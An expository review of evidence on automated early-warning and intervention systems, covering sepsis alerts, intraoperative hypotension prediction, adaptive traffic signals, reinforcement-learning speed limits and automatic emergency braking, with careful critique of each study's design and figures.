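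Some still support early pacing because a successful burst can spare the patient a shock. *Early is on time* describes a function in newer Biotronik devices that can pace after 12 fast beats out of 16. The function's benefits remain understudied, and the paper compares it with later pacing using remote monitoring records, without random assignment.

*Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* suggests a quite different approach, in which a patient who is still conscious could use a phone app to confirm whether treatment is needed. Heart rate alone is a poor guide to whether someone is about to collapse, and the patient's answer would tell the device directly what it otherwise has to infer. The idea is only a concept so far, and the device would still have to act alone if the patient did not answer.

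### Where else waiting might help

The trials tested only implanted defibrillators, and the case for waiting depends on features that other automated systems may not share. Many fast heart rhythms end without treatment, and patients often stay conscious during the slower ones for long enough that the device can wait to see whether the rhythm ends. Even in MADIT-RIT, no device waited more than 2.5 seconds to begin treating a rhythm of 250 beats per minute or more. It is usually better for an insulin pump to stop delivery early, and a car that waits another second to brake may crash.

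The method of these trials is easier to apply to other systems than their results. Every patient in MADIT-RIT had a working defibrillator, and the researchers randomised only the settings that determined when it would act. Developers of other systems with adjustable thresholds or delays could run similar trials, which would avoid much of the ethical difficulty of withholding the system from a control group.

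## Studies of hospital warnings that prompt treatment before a diagnosis

Unlike insulin pumps and defibrillators, which treat their wearers directly, most hospital warning systems alert a nurse or doctor, who may start treatment before the patient has a diagnosis. A trial of a warning system therefore tests the prediction, the staff's response and the treatment together, and a disappointing result can come from any of them.

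### Sepsis and early antibiotics

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates of 48.9 million cases and about 11 million deaths a year worldwide. The early signs, such as a fast pulse, rapid breathing and confusion, also occur in patients who are dehydrated, bleeding or in pain. To confirm an infection, laboratories try to grow bacteria from the patient's blood, which usually takes a day or more and often fails even when the patient has sepsis. Blood pressure can collapse within hours, so doctors often give antibiotics on suspicion and stop or change them when the results arrive.

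Antibiotics and fluids work better when patients receive them earlier, but the effect of an hour's delay is hard to measure. Much of the evidence compares patients treated sooner with patients treated later, but doctors tend to treat the most obviously ill first. A delay is also likely to matter more for a patient whose blood pressure is already falling than for one with a mild infection.

Many hospitals judge their sepsis care by whether staff complete a standard set of steps, called a bundle. The bundle in Boussina and colleagues' study included blood cultures before antibiotics, antibiotics within three hours, a large volume of fluid, and tests for lactate, a substance that builds up when tissues lack oxygen.

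### From the patient record to the order

Boussina and colleagues studied COMPOSER, a neural network used in two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego. Every hour, software collects each patient's vital signs, laboratory results, age, sex, medicines and existing illnesses. COMPOSER uses these data to score the patient's risk of developing sepsis within the next four hours. If the data differ too much from the cases it was trained on, perhaps because someone mistyped a reading, COMPOSER labels the case "indeterminate" and raises no alarm. If the score is above a threshold, the software adds it to the patient's record.

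COMPOSER's warning appears only when a nurse opens the patient's record. It lists the main reasons for the score, and the nurse can reply that there is no sign of infection, that treatment or tests are already under way, or that they will tell the doctor immediately. The third reply lets the nurse message the doctor from the same screen. The doctor then decides whether to order tests, fluids or antibiotics. Two people therefore make a decision before the patient receives a drug, and on the ten-level scale of automation, COMPOSER only gives advice.

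The developers set the threshold to catch 80 per cent of cases. In earlier tests, about 20 per cent of alarms at that setting were correct. That is good enough to justify asking nurses to check 100 patients, because a check is quick, but it would be a weak reason to give them all an antibiotic. The design depends on staff applying a higher threshold for giving the drug than the software uses for sending an alert. If staff treat each alert as a diagnosis, they will give the drug at a threshold chosen for a quick check.

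### Observational studies of TREWS and COMPOSER

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed TREWS, a machine-learning system that monitored 590,736 patients in five hospitals. They analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026), reports that patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had an adjusted death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7 per cent. Medical Xpress (2022) reports a reduction of 4.5 points among patients whom the system had also marked as high risk. It also reports that several of the researchers had financial ties to Bayesian Health, the company behind TREWS.

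The study compares quick and slow responses among patients who all had alerts, so it cannot show how many patients would have died in the same hospitals without TREWS. The quick and slow groups may also have differed in other ways. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* gives the example of an overwhelmed care team, which might leave an alert unanswered for three hours and also give worse care generally. Roy Adams, who co-wrote the study, replied that such factors had little effect on how staff responded. The patient's own condition may still have mattered, because doctors can confirm a textbook case in minutes, while a patient with several overlapping illnesses takes longer to assess and may be more likely to die anyway. Taj and colleagues rate the study at serious risk of bias for reasons like these.

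Boussina and colleagues compared 5,065 patients with sepsis in the 705 days before COMPOSER's launch in December 2022 with 1,152 in the 145 days after it. The death rate fell from 10.3 to 9.5 per cent, a difference of about nine lives among the later patients. The published benefit is larger, a relative reduction of 17 per cent or 22 lives, because it compares the 9.5 per cent with the 11.4 per cent that a statistical model predicted would have died without COMPOSER. The model took account of the season, how busy the departments were and how ill the patients were. The confidence interval for the adjusted reduction ran from 0.3 to 3.5 percentage points, so the number of lives saved could be as low as three or four.

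A rough calculation suggests that 22 is too high an estimate of the deaths the alerts prevented. The system raised about 1,100 alerts in those 145 days. If 20 per cent were right, as in the earlier tests, only about 225 of the 1,152 patients with sepsis had an alert. At the predicted death rate, about 26 of them would have died. Treatment prompted by the alerts would have had to save 22 of those 26, and no known sepsis treatment is that effective. The share of alerts that were right may have been higher in use than in the tests, and Boussina and colleagues suggest that the launch may have made staff more alert to sepsis in general. The statistical model may also have predicted too many deaths. The fall in deaths was significant at only one of the two hospitals.

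The changes in treatment were also modest. Bundle completion was 53.4 per cent, compared with a predicted 48.4 per cent, and 84.6 per cent of patients received antibiotics on time, compared with a predicted 82.8 per cent. Patients received antibiotics much sooner when nurses said they would tell the doctor immediately than when nurses suspected no infection, but this would probably have been true without COMPOSER, since nurses are more likely to call a doctor about a patient who looks infected.

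A third American system, the Advance Alert Monitor, was tested with a stronger comparison. It uses a statistical formula to predict general deterioration, and nurses at a remote centre review its hourly scores and call the hospital's emergency team if they are worried. A health system introduced it at 19 hospitals in stages, so researchers could compare patients at hospitals that had it with similar patients at hospitals still waiting for it. Taj and colleagues studied 43,949 hospital stays in which the score reached the alert level. Deaths within 30 days were 16 per cent lower where the programme was running (relative risk 0.84, confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). Hospitals did not join in random order, and those with better computer systems or emergency teams may have joined first.

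### The Epic Sepsis Model

The Epic Sepsis Model, the most widely used American sepsis model, performed poorly in an independent test. Epic built it into the electronic record systems it sells, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays. According to the review *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, the model caught 33 per cent of sepsis cases, and 12 per cent of its alarms were right. It interrupted staff with alarms for 18 per cent of all patients.

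Part of the problem was that the model had apparently learned to detect signs in the record that a doctor was already worried. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, it identified high-risk patients in 87 per cent of cases, but in only 63 per cent when researchers restricted it to data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and in 53 per cent with only data from before a blood culture was ordered. These percentages seem to be AUC values, for which guessing would score 50. An alarm based on signs of a doctor's concern can score well in tests but gives the doctor no new information.

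Epic has since released a second version, which hospitals can train on their own patients' records. The Michigan results do not apply to it, and because each hospital's copy may differ, good results at one hospital do not guarantee them at another. Other developers' models have also lost accuracy when used in new hospitals. Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues (2025), in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, mention one whose AUC fell from 0.86 in the hospital that developed it to 0.76 elsewhere. A silent test on local patients, as described earlier, would show a hospital how accurate its own copy is.

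### Randomised trials

Five randomised trials provide better evidence on whether warnings help. They tested quite different systems, and two covered patients at risk of dying from any cause, not only sepsis.

| Trial | What researchers randomised | Size | Warning | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American emergency department, 2022 | Patients | 598 patients | Epic Sepsis Model, with a message to a pharmacist | No separate benefit reported |
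| Thai emergency department, 2024 | Shifts | 574 patients | Learned model, compared with a rule-based alert | No benefit reported |
| SCREEN, Saudi Arabia, 2024 | Order in which 45 wards started | About 60,000 patients | Fixed rule with three criteria | 15% lower in hospital within 90 days |
| Electrocardiogram trial, Taiwan, 2024 | Patients | 15,965 patients | Learned model that reads heart tracings | 3.6% compared with 4.3% within 90 days |
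| CONCERN, United States, 2025 | 74 hospital units | 60,893 hospital stays | Learned model of nurses' record-keeping | 36% lower hazard |

The American emergency department trial used the first version of Epic's model. Patients in the warning group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. Over 28 days, they spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. A model that did badly in Michigan may still have helped in a hospital where each alarm also went to a pharmacist, who could speed up delivery of the antibiotic. The trial covered a single hospital, and nobody has repeated the result on a larger scale.

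In the Thai trial, 68.4 per cent of patients received antibiotics within an hour with the learned model, compared with 60.1 per cent with the older rule-based alert. Within three hours, the figures were 94.5 and 89.0 per cent. The median time to antibiotics was only four minutes shorter with the learned model, at 46 minutes compared with 50. Staff were already fast, which left little room for improvement, and a trial of this size could not have detected a modest effect on deaths. Taj and colleagues also have some concerns about the design. The researchers randomised shifts, and staff knew which alert was in use when they identified the patients. The groups were unequal, with 256 patients in one and 318 in the other.

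SCREEN, reported in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024), was about 100 times larger. It tested an alert that uses no machine learning and goes off when a patient meets at least two of three criteria: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. The software ran on all 45 wards from the start, but staff could not see the alerts at first. Every two months, five more randomly chosen wards began to see them. According to the trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, each alert went to the bedside nurse, the nurse in charge and the medical team, and both the bedside nurse and a doctor had to acknowledge it.

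In the SCREEN trial, the adjusted relative risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 0.85 with visible alerts (confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93). HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reports that staff were also more likely to test lactate and order intravenous fluids after an alert. Earlier that year, Boussina and colleagues wrote that older rule-based alerts sometimes sped up care but did not improve patients' outcomes. SCREEN is good evidence that a simple rule can improve outcomes when trained staff have to respond to it.

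The main doubt about SCREEN comes from its design, which placed most of the patients without alerts at the beginning of the trial and most of those with alerts at the end. COVID-19 arrived during the trial, which ran from October 2019 to July 2021, and the hospitals turned some of the wards over to COVID-19 patients. The analysis adjusted for the period, but no adjustment can fully separate the effect of the alerts from such a large change in who was on the wards and how staff treated them.

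The Taiwanese trial tested software that analyses an electrocardiogram, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, and warns the doctor if the patient is at high risk of death. Most of the benefit was in patients the software classed as high risk, whose hazard of death fell by 31 per cent (hazard ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.90). If the warnings caused the benefit, this is the group in which it should appear. The warning did not specify a disease or a treatment, so doctors had to work out what to do.

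Nurses often sense a patient's decline before the vital signs change much. A worried nurse checks the patient more often, takes readings at unusual hours and adds comments to the record. The CONCERN software detects these patterns and displays a risk level to the whole team. Sarah Rossetti and colleagues randomised 74 units in two American health systems and reported a hazard ratio for death of 0.64 with the warnings (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.78). Unplanned transfers to intensive care were 25 per cent more common, which may mean that patients got there while treatment could still help.

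The Epic model also seems to have relied on clinicians' suspicions, but it warned clinicians who already had them. CONCERN can alert a doctor to a nurse's worry that the doctor does not yet share. Still, a 36 per cent reduction is surprisingly large for a system that prescribes no treatment, and another trial in different hospitals would make it more convincing.

These trials do not show that learned models are better than fixed rules. Only the Thai trial compared the two directly, and it found a small gain in speed. The trials suggest that the response to an alarm matters a great deal, since the systems with good results sent alarms to someone who could act on them, and the one in SCREEN also required a reply.

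*Development to implementation to evaluation* (Morrison, Overley and colleagues, 2026) describes PRECISE, a trial of treatment choice after doctors have recognised sepsis, which began at six hospitals in Atlanta in June 2024. Its software sorts patients with sepsis into subtypes and, in a randomised comparison, can suggest an alternative to the intravenous fluid the doctor has ordered. The trial addresses the effect of treatment, which a risk score does not measure.

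### Predicting low blood pressure during surgery

Anaesthetic drugs lower blood pressure. Anaesthetists try to keep the mean arterial pressure, the average over a heartbeat, above about 65 millimetres of mercury, because patients whose pressure falls lower or stays low for longer more often have kidney and heart damage afterwards. Edwards Lifesciences developed the Hypotension Prediction Index to warn of these drops in pressure. It uses a machine-learned formula to analyse the shape of the pressure wave in an artery and produce a score from 0 to 100 for the risk that pressure will soon drop below 65. An alarm sounds when the score reaches 85. The anaesthetist then decides whether to give fluid, give a drug that raises blood pressure, or wait.

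Two small randomised trials in 2020 had different results. Both multiplied how far pressure fell below 65 by how long it stayed there, then divided by the length of the operation. For example, a pressure of 55 for 10 minutes in a 200-minute operation gives 0.5. Marije Wijnberge and colleagues in Amsterdam randomised 68 patients and found a median of 0.10 with the index and 0.44 without it. Kamal Maheshwari and colleagues randomised 214 patients in the United States and found a median of 0.14 in both groups.

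The comparison groups may explain much of the disagreement. In Maheshwari's trial, patients treated without the index had little low blood pressure, almost as little as patients treated with it in Wijnberge's trial. Clinicians in Maheshwari's trial also gave no treatment after about half of the alarms. Wijnberge's result therefore shows that the index, together with instructions on how to respond, can reduce low blood pressure where there is a lot of it, but not that the index was better than telling anaesthetists to treat falling pressure sooner.

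In 2022, Josephine Enevoldsen and Simon Vistisen argued that the original validation had exaggerated the index's accuracy. The validation compared moments before a drop with moments when pressure was above 75, and left out most of the moments in between. Someone whose pressure is 68 is more likely to fall below 65 soon than someone at 90, so even the current pressure would look like an excellent predictor on data selected this way. The index might therefore add very little to the pressure reading already on the monitor.

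A group that included Edwards employees replied in 2024 with a new analysis of about 2,000 patients, which kept those moments in. For drops five minutes ahead, the index's AUC was about 0.92, slightly lower than with the original method, and the group concluded that it still predicted well. This result counters the criticism that the index predicts badly. But current blood pressure alone had an AUC of about 0.93, which supports the criticism that the index adds little. A hospital could probably get most of the same warning by setting the ordinary pressure alarm at 70 or 75 instead of 65.

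In a larger trial, Javier Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues (2025) randomised 917 patients having abdominal surgery in Spain to test whether the index improved their outcomes. Moderate or severe kidney injury occurred in 6.1 per cent of patients with the index and 7.0 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval for the relative risk ran from 0.54 to 1.49, so a useful benefit and some harm both remain possible. For now, the case for the index depends on blood pressure readings, a surrogate for the organ damage anaesthetists want to prevent.

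### Unneeded antibiotics and overdiagnosis

A false sepsis alert may lead staff to give antibiotics to a patient who has no infection. Antibiotics can cause allergic reactions and kidney damage, and they promote resistant bacteria, which can also harm other patients. They also kill harmless gut bacteria, which allows *Clostridioides difficile* to multiply and cause severe diarrhoea. Researchers have linked one electronic sepsis alert to increases in antibiotic use and *C. difficile* infections. A mistaken diagnosis of sepsis can also delay the correct diagnosis. Shamim Nemati, one of COMPOSER's developers, told Physician's Weekly that false alarms can distract staff from "other impending life-threatening issues".

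Studies of sepsis warnings often leave out these harms because they follow only patients who turn out to have sepsis. Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine the effects on patients without it. If 20 per cent of COMPOSER's alerts were right, about 900 of the 1,100 alerts were for patients without sepsis. The study cannot show how many of them received unnecessary antibiotics, so it cannot establish whether the system did more good than harm.

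Overdiagnosis can also make a warning look more effective than it is. Hospitals have no definitive test for sepsis. Like many researchers, Boussina and colleagues identified cases partly by whether doctors had ordered a blood culture and given at least four days of antibiotics. If alerts lead doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for more patients with mild illness, some of those patients will count as sepsis cases. Hardly any of them will die, so the death rate among patients counted as having sepsis will fall even if the alerts save no lives.

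In the COMPOSER study, sepsis cases rose by about 11 per cent, from 7.2 a day before the launch to 7.9 a day after it. If all the extra patients had been mildly ill and survived, this alone would have lowered the death rate from 10.3 to 9.3 per cent, more than the fall the hospitals observed. The increase could also have other causes, such as winter infections, and a large effect from mild cases is less likely because patients' average severity at diagnosis hardly changed. SCREEN avoids the problem because it counted deaths among all patients on the wards, whether or not they were diagnosed with sepsis.

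### Alarm fatigue

False alarms also wear down hospital staff, a problem known as alarm fatigue. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13 per cent of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. By contrast, nurses closed 5.9 per cent of COMPOSER's alerts without replying. COMPOSER was not much more precise than the Epic model had been in the Michigan test, but each nurse received fewer than two alerts a month. The number of alerts may matter as much as the proportion that are false. However, the COMPOSER study lasted less than five months, and nurses might dismiss more alerts over a longer period.

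Simple scoring systems can also raise false alarms. Hospitals in England use NEWS2, which gives points for abnormal vital signs and calls for an emergency response at a score of 7. Joshi, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*, describe how a patient whose breathing is always fast because of a long-term condition can trigger alerts repeatedly without getting worse. The patient suffers too, from broken sleep, repeated examinations and the impression of being in danger.

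Joshi and colleagues built a model that uses changes over the previous 12 hours, laboratory results and other details. In records from a hospital in Wigan, 60 per cent of its red alerts were right, compared with 16 per cent for NEWS2. The two systems identified similar shares of the patients who deteriorated. This comparison may be unfair to NEWS2, because staff were acting on its alarms at the time, which can make correct alarms look false. The new model has been tested only on stored records, so it is not yet known whether staff would respond better to its alerts or whether fewer patients would die.

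## Field studies of automated traffic control and braking

Traffic lights and speed limits apply to every driver who reaches them, and an emergency brake can act before the driver notices anything, whereas a nurse or doctor can disregard a hospital warning. Cities and carmakers have rarely assigned these traffic and braking systems at random, so most of the evidence comes from comparing one period with another, or vehicles that have a system with vehicles that don't.

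### How an adaptive signal chooses the next green

Ordinary traffic lights follow a timetable that engineers work out from past traffic counts. Adaptive signals use cameras, radar or sensors in the road to detect approaching traffic, and adjust their timings in real time.

Suppose a main road has the green light at a junction with a side street, where six cars are waiting. Detectors further up the main road show ten cars approaching two seconds apart, the first due in 15 seconds. Waiting cars leave one every two seconds once they have a green light, and no cars move for five seconds each time the lights change. The controller compares switching to the side street immediately with holding the main road's green until the ten cars have passed.

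If the signal switches, the side-street cars leave between 5 and 15 seconds from now, for a total wait of 60 seconds. The main road turns green again after 22 seconds, which delays each of the ten cars approaching on it by 7 seconds. If the signal holds, those ten cars are not delayed, but the first side-street car waits 40 seconds. The better plan changes if the group on the main road is only 5 seconds away.

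| Main-road cars arrive in | Plan | Side-street waiting (seconds) | Main-road waiting (seconds) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | Switch now | 60 | 70 | 130 |
| 15 seconds | Hold the green | 270 | 0 | 270 |
| 5 seconds | Switch now | 60 | 170 | 230 |
| 5 seconds | Hold the green | 210 | 0 | 210 |

A real controller compares many more plans and repeats the comparison when new vehicles appear. It searches through possible schedules, which does not require machine learning, although the software that detects vehicles in camera images may use it.

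The choice with the lowest total wait can still leave some people worse off. In the last row, the side-street drivers wait an extra 150 seconds between them to save the main road 170. If the main road is always busier, drivers on the same side street may face longer waits all day. The result also depends on whether the controller counts vehicles or people. Suppose the first vehicle in the side street is a bus with 30 people on board, and every car has one occupant. The total wait for all these people is 375 seconds if the lights switch and 1,080 if they hold, so the bus should go first. A controller that counts vehicles would hold it back. Pedestrians are also easy to leave out. Suppose that, in the original example, four people are waiting to cross the main road, which they can do while the side street has a green light. Including them raises the totals to 250 seconds for switching and 330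 for holding, which again reverses the choice.

### Surtrac and other city systems

Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute developed Surtrac for city streets where several heavy traffic flows compete and change during the day. The system is decentralised, so each junction works out its own timings. In 2012, the developers tried it at nine junctions in the East Liberty district of Pittsburgh. *A decentralized signal system pilot showed overall improvements* (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2013) reports average improvements of more than 25 per cent in travel time, speed, number of stops and waiting time over twelve routes through the area. A later description by the department gives reductions of 40 per cent in waiting and 20 per cent in emissions. The waiting and travel time figures are compatible because waiting is only part of a journey. If a four-minute trip includes two and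 a half minutes at red lights, cutting the waiting by 40 per cent shortens the trip by a quarter.

Smith, Barlow and colleagues (2013), who built Surtrac, compared it with the signal timings it replaced. The result depends heavily on how good the old timings were. If nobody had revised them for years, new fixed timings might have produced part of the gain. The developers then extended Surtrac to nine more junctions and found much the same reductions there (Barlow, Smith and colleagues, 2014, *Real-Time Traffic Control for Urban Environments*). The first result is therefore unlikely to be luck, but the same team ran both studies and used the same kind of comparison.

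An average over twelve routes can also include a route that became slower, and vehicle travel times do not show how long pedestrians waited to cross. The emissions figure is probably an estimate, since traffic studies usually calculate emissions from speeds and stops rather than measuring exhaust.

Google's Green Light uses driving data from Google Maps to find junctions where changing the signal timetable would reduce stopping. City engineers decide whether to make the change, so the system gives advice and is not an anticipatory intervention. Google reports up to 30 per cent fewer stops and up to 10 per cent lower emissions at junctions. These are the best results, so a city cannot use them to estimate its average gain. Alibaba, which developed the City Brain traffic system in Hangzhou, has reported faster journeys there. Hangzhou was building metro lines and restricting car use in the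 same period, so a citywide before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the effect of the signals.

A city could get much better evidence quite cheaply by comparing adaptive signals with a fixed timetable at the same junctions. Adaptive signals can usually return to a fixed timetable, so engineers could run each for a week at a time, in random order, over several months. Roadworks, weather and seasonal traffic would affect both about equally. As in the defibrillator trials, only the settings would change, so every junction would have working equipment throughout. Observers could time buses, side streets and pedestrian crossings as well as cars on the main road.

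### Speed limits on Interstate 24

When traffic ahead has slowed to 20 miles an hour, drivers who arrive at 70 have to brake hard, and some hit the car in front. Variable speed limits are meant to slow drivers in stages over the last mile or two. On Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, a controller trained by reinforcement learning has set these limits since March 2024. Its developers describe it as the first of its kind on a real road. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the controller and its results in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit*.

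The controlled stretch is 17 miles long and carries more than 160,000 vehicles a day. It has 67 gantries with electronic signs, about half a mile apart in each direction. Every 30 seconds, the software chooses a limit for each gantry using five numbers:

- the speed of the traffic at a nearby roadside radar sensor, usually just past the gantry
- the occupancy there, meaning roughly how much of the time a vehicle is in front of the sensor
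- the speed at the sensor for the next gantry upstream
- the occupancy at that upstream sensor
- the limit it has just chosen for the next gantry downstream

The sensor data are averages over 90 seconds. The software can set a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 miles an hour, and the sign shows the same limit for every lane.

The team trained the software in a traffic simulator, on a seven-mile stretch with eight gantries. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and gradually favours those that earn a higher numerical reward. The program was rewarded for setting high speed limits on a clear road and for slowing traffic smoothly before the end of a queue, and penalised for setting high limits in congestion. The simulation assumed that only 5 per cent of drivers would obey the signs, although each obedient driver also holds back those behind. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues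 (2024), in *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*, measured the mismatch between simulated and real traffic and concluded that the software coped with it.

Fixed rules limit the speeds the software can set. The limit must not drop by more than 10 miles an hour from one gantry to the next, so if the next sign ahead shows 40, the software can choose only 30, 40 or 50. Other rules can then override its choice. If it picks 70 in heavy traffic that is moving at 43, the sign shows 50. Where the permanent maximum is 55, a choice of 70 becomes 55, and control-room staff can set lower maximums for roadworks. A sign must not show a higher limit than both the sign before it and the sign after it, so a sequence of 30, 60 and 50 becomes 30, 50 and 50. The control centre's own software then checks the limits again before posting them.

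According to Zhang and colleagues, the learned controller's choice stands up to 98 per cent of the time, but the fixed rules affect the speed limits more than that figure suggests. It leaves out the gantries with lower maximums and includes the quiet hours, when 70 is the obvious choice. With all gantries included, the choice stands 81 per cent of the time westbound and 87 per cent eastbound. Most of the replacements simply cut a choice down to a gantry's lower maximum when traffic is light. On the gantries with a 70 limit, the rules replace choices more often at peak times, and in the eastbound peak they replaced 13.5 per cent. Options that the step-down rule removed in advance do not count as replacements.

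### Measured and simulated results on I-24

The researchers tested the warnings using speeds from a four-mile section with 276 cameras on 15 weekday mornings. They calculated how imaginary cars would have moved through the recorded traffic. Whenever one of these cars was about to fall below 30 miles an hour, the sign before it should have shown 30. The signs did so 88.6 per cent of the time with the learned controller, and would have done so 74.4 per cent of the time with the rule-based controller that previously ran them. About 1.6 per cent of warnings were false with either controller.

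This result is partly a simulation, using real traffic speeds but simulated cars. The older controller ran in the background without changing any signs. The test shows which controller's limits fitted that morning's traffic better, but not how drivers would have responded to the other set of limits or whether fewer would have crashed.

When the researchers scored the learned controller against the same radar readings that it used as input, it appeared to be right 98 per cent of the time, almost ten points more than when they scored it against camera data. Trials of insulin pumps have a similar weakness when one sensor both controls the pump and measures the result.

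The controller also lowered the limits when unusual congestion formed, such as a queue behind a crash. It did so less than a minute after the congestion began, on average, compared with 2.15 minutes for the older controller. A record of the congestion took more than nine minutes to appear in the control centre's database. Some control-room staff now check the nearby cameras when they see an unexpected low limit.

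Zhang and colleagues compared crashes in the year before the signs came into use, in June 2023, with crashes in the year after. They separated crashes that happened while the nearest sign showed a reduced limit from those that happened at other times. For the earlier year, they ran recorded traffic data through the software to find out when the signs would have shown a reduced limit.

| Crashes a month | Year before | Year after | Change |
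|---|---|---|---|
| Signs active | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Signs inactive | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Both together | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |
| Secondary crashes, which follow from an earlier one | 7.2 | 3.6 | −50% |

The paper's abstract reports a 26 per cent fall in the crash rate, apparently by adding the 14 per cent fall in slow-traffic crashes to the 12 per cent rise in other crashes. It is more usual to assume that, without the signs, crashes in slow traffic would also have risen by 12 per cent, to about 20.7 a month. The actual figure was 24 per cent below that. But this assumption is doubtful, because crashes in stop-and-go traffic and crashes on a clear road have different causes. The total number of crashes hardly changed while traffic grew by 6.6 per cent, so a more cautious estimate is a fall of 5 or 6 per cent in crashes per vehicle.

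The 14 per cent fall is from 221 crashes a year to roughly 190, a difference that chance could explain. Secondary crashes, in which a driver runs into the queue behind an earlier crash, are the kind the signs should help prevent. They fell from about 86 to 43, which is much harder to attribute to chance. Zhang and colleagues call these results preliminary. They also pooled the results from the two controllers, and the rule-based one ran the signs for more than eight of the twelve months. The crash figures are therefore evidence about variable speed limits but provide little evidence about reinforcement learning.

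Algorithms based on formulas can also control traffic well. Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier trial on 14 kilometres of the A12 motorway in the Netherlands, where an algorithm based on the theory of traffic waves dissolved nearly 80 per cent of the waves it acted on.

### The time-to-collision rule

Automatic emergency braking uses a much shorter forecast. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, it can also add braking force when the driver brakes too lightly.

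Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, about 45 miles an hour, behind a van travelling at 8, so the gap shrinks by 12 metres every second. When the gap is 30 metres, the time to collision is 2.5 seconds and a warning sounds. At 18 metres, the time is 1.5 seconds and the driver still hasn't reacted, so the car brakes. On a dry road it can slow by about 8 metres per second every second. Matching the van's speed then uses up 12²/(2 × 8), or 9 metres of the gap, which leaves 9 metres. On a wet road with half the grip, matching speeds would use up all 18 metres.

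Braking can generally still prevent a crash if the time to collision is more than v/(2a), where v is the closing speed and a is the braking rate. This minimum time grows with speed, and is about 1.7 seconds for a car approaching a stationary vehicle at 62 miles an hour. A driver can steer two metres sideways in roughly a second at any speed, if the tyres grip well. At high speeds, the system therefore has to brake while an attentive driver might still be about to steer round the obstacle. If the driver would have done so, the braking was a false alarm. A manufacturer can reduce false alarms by making the car wait longer before braking, but the car will then hit some obstacles that earlier braking would have avoided, although braking will still reduce the speed of impact.

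Automatic braking systems have even less time to react to pedestrians. A car travelling at 30 miles an hour needs about 11 metres to stop once it brakes. If someone walks out from behind a parked van one second before the car would reach them, the car is 13 metres away, and the system has less than two-tenths of a second to recognise a person and apply the brakes.

### Crash records of cars with and without automatic braking

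The largest recent study is PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025). PARTS is a partnership between carmakers and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator. MITRE, an independent organisation, runs the partnership and did the analysis. Nine carmakers supplied the equipment lists of 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023. MITRE matched these lists to police crash reports from 16 states and found 7.7 million of the vehicles in the reports.

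The researchers did not know how far each of these cars had been driven, so they estimated exposure from crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind, which automatic braking should not affect. They compared the number of these crashes with the number in which the car ran into the vehicle in front. For example, if cars without the system hit 100 vehicles for every 100 times they are struck from behind, and cars with it hit 51, the system appears to prevent 49 per cent of crashes into the vehicle in front. The analysis also adjusted for the driver's age, alcohol, weather, speed limit, model year and other factors.

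Cars with automatic braking had 49.1 per cent fewer crashes into the vehicle in front (95 per cent confidence interval 48.5 to 49.7). The reduction was 55.3 per cent for crashes with a moderate or worse injury and 41.8 per cent for crashes with a fatal or serious injury (interval 36.2 to 46.9). Newer cars had a larger reduction, 51.6 per cent for model years 2021 to 2023 compared with 45.5 per cent for 2015 to 2017.

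The result for pedestrians was much weaker. Cars with pedestrian braking had 8.5 per cent fewer injury crashes in which they hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a vehicle. The estimated reduction for fatal and serious injuries was 10 per cent, but there were too few such crashes to be confident of any benefit. MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance*, an earlier analysis of the same vehicles, found a reduction of 9 per cent.

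Darkness is probably part of the reason, since most pedestrian deaths happen after dark. ConsumerAffairs' *Pedestrian safety tech improving, but still inconsistent at night, AAA finds* reports that in night tests by AAA, the American motoring organisation, the success rate of pedestrian braking rose from zero in 2019 to 60 per cent in 2025. In some of the tests, high-visibility clothing stopped the system from detecting the pedestrian, and according to Streetsblog USA's *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* (2025), AAA's researchers advised drivers not to rely on the technology alone. Given the improvement since 2019, the newest cars may do better than the 8.5 per cent in the crash records, which end with model year 2023.

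PARTS's method has an advantage over those of the Pittsburgh and Nashville studies because the cars with and without the system used the same roads in the same years. A wet winter or a rise in traffic would affect both groups. Researchers cannot make this comparison for a traffic light or a speed sign, because it acts on everyone who passes.

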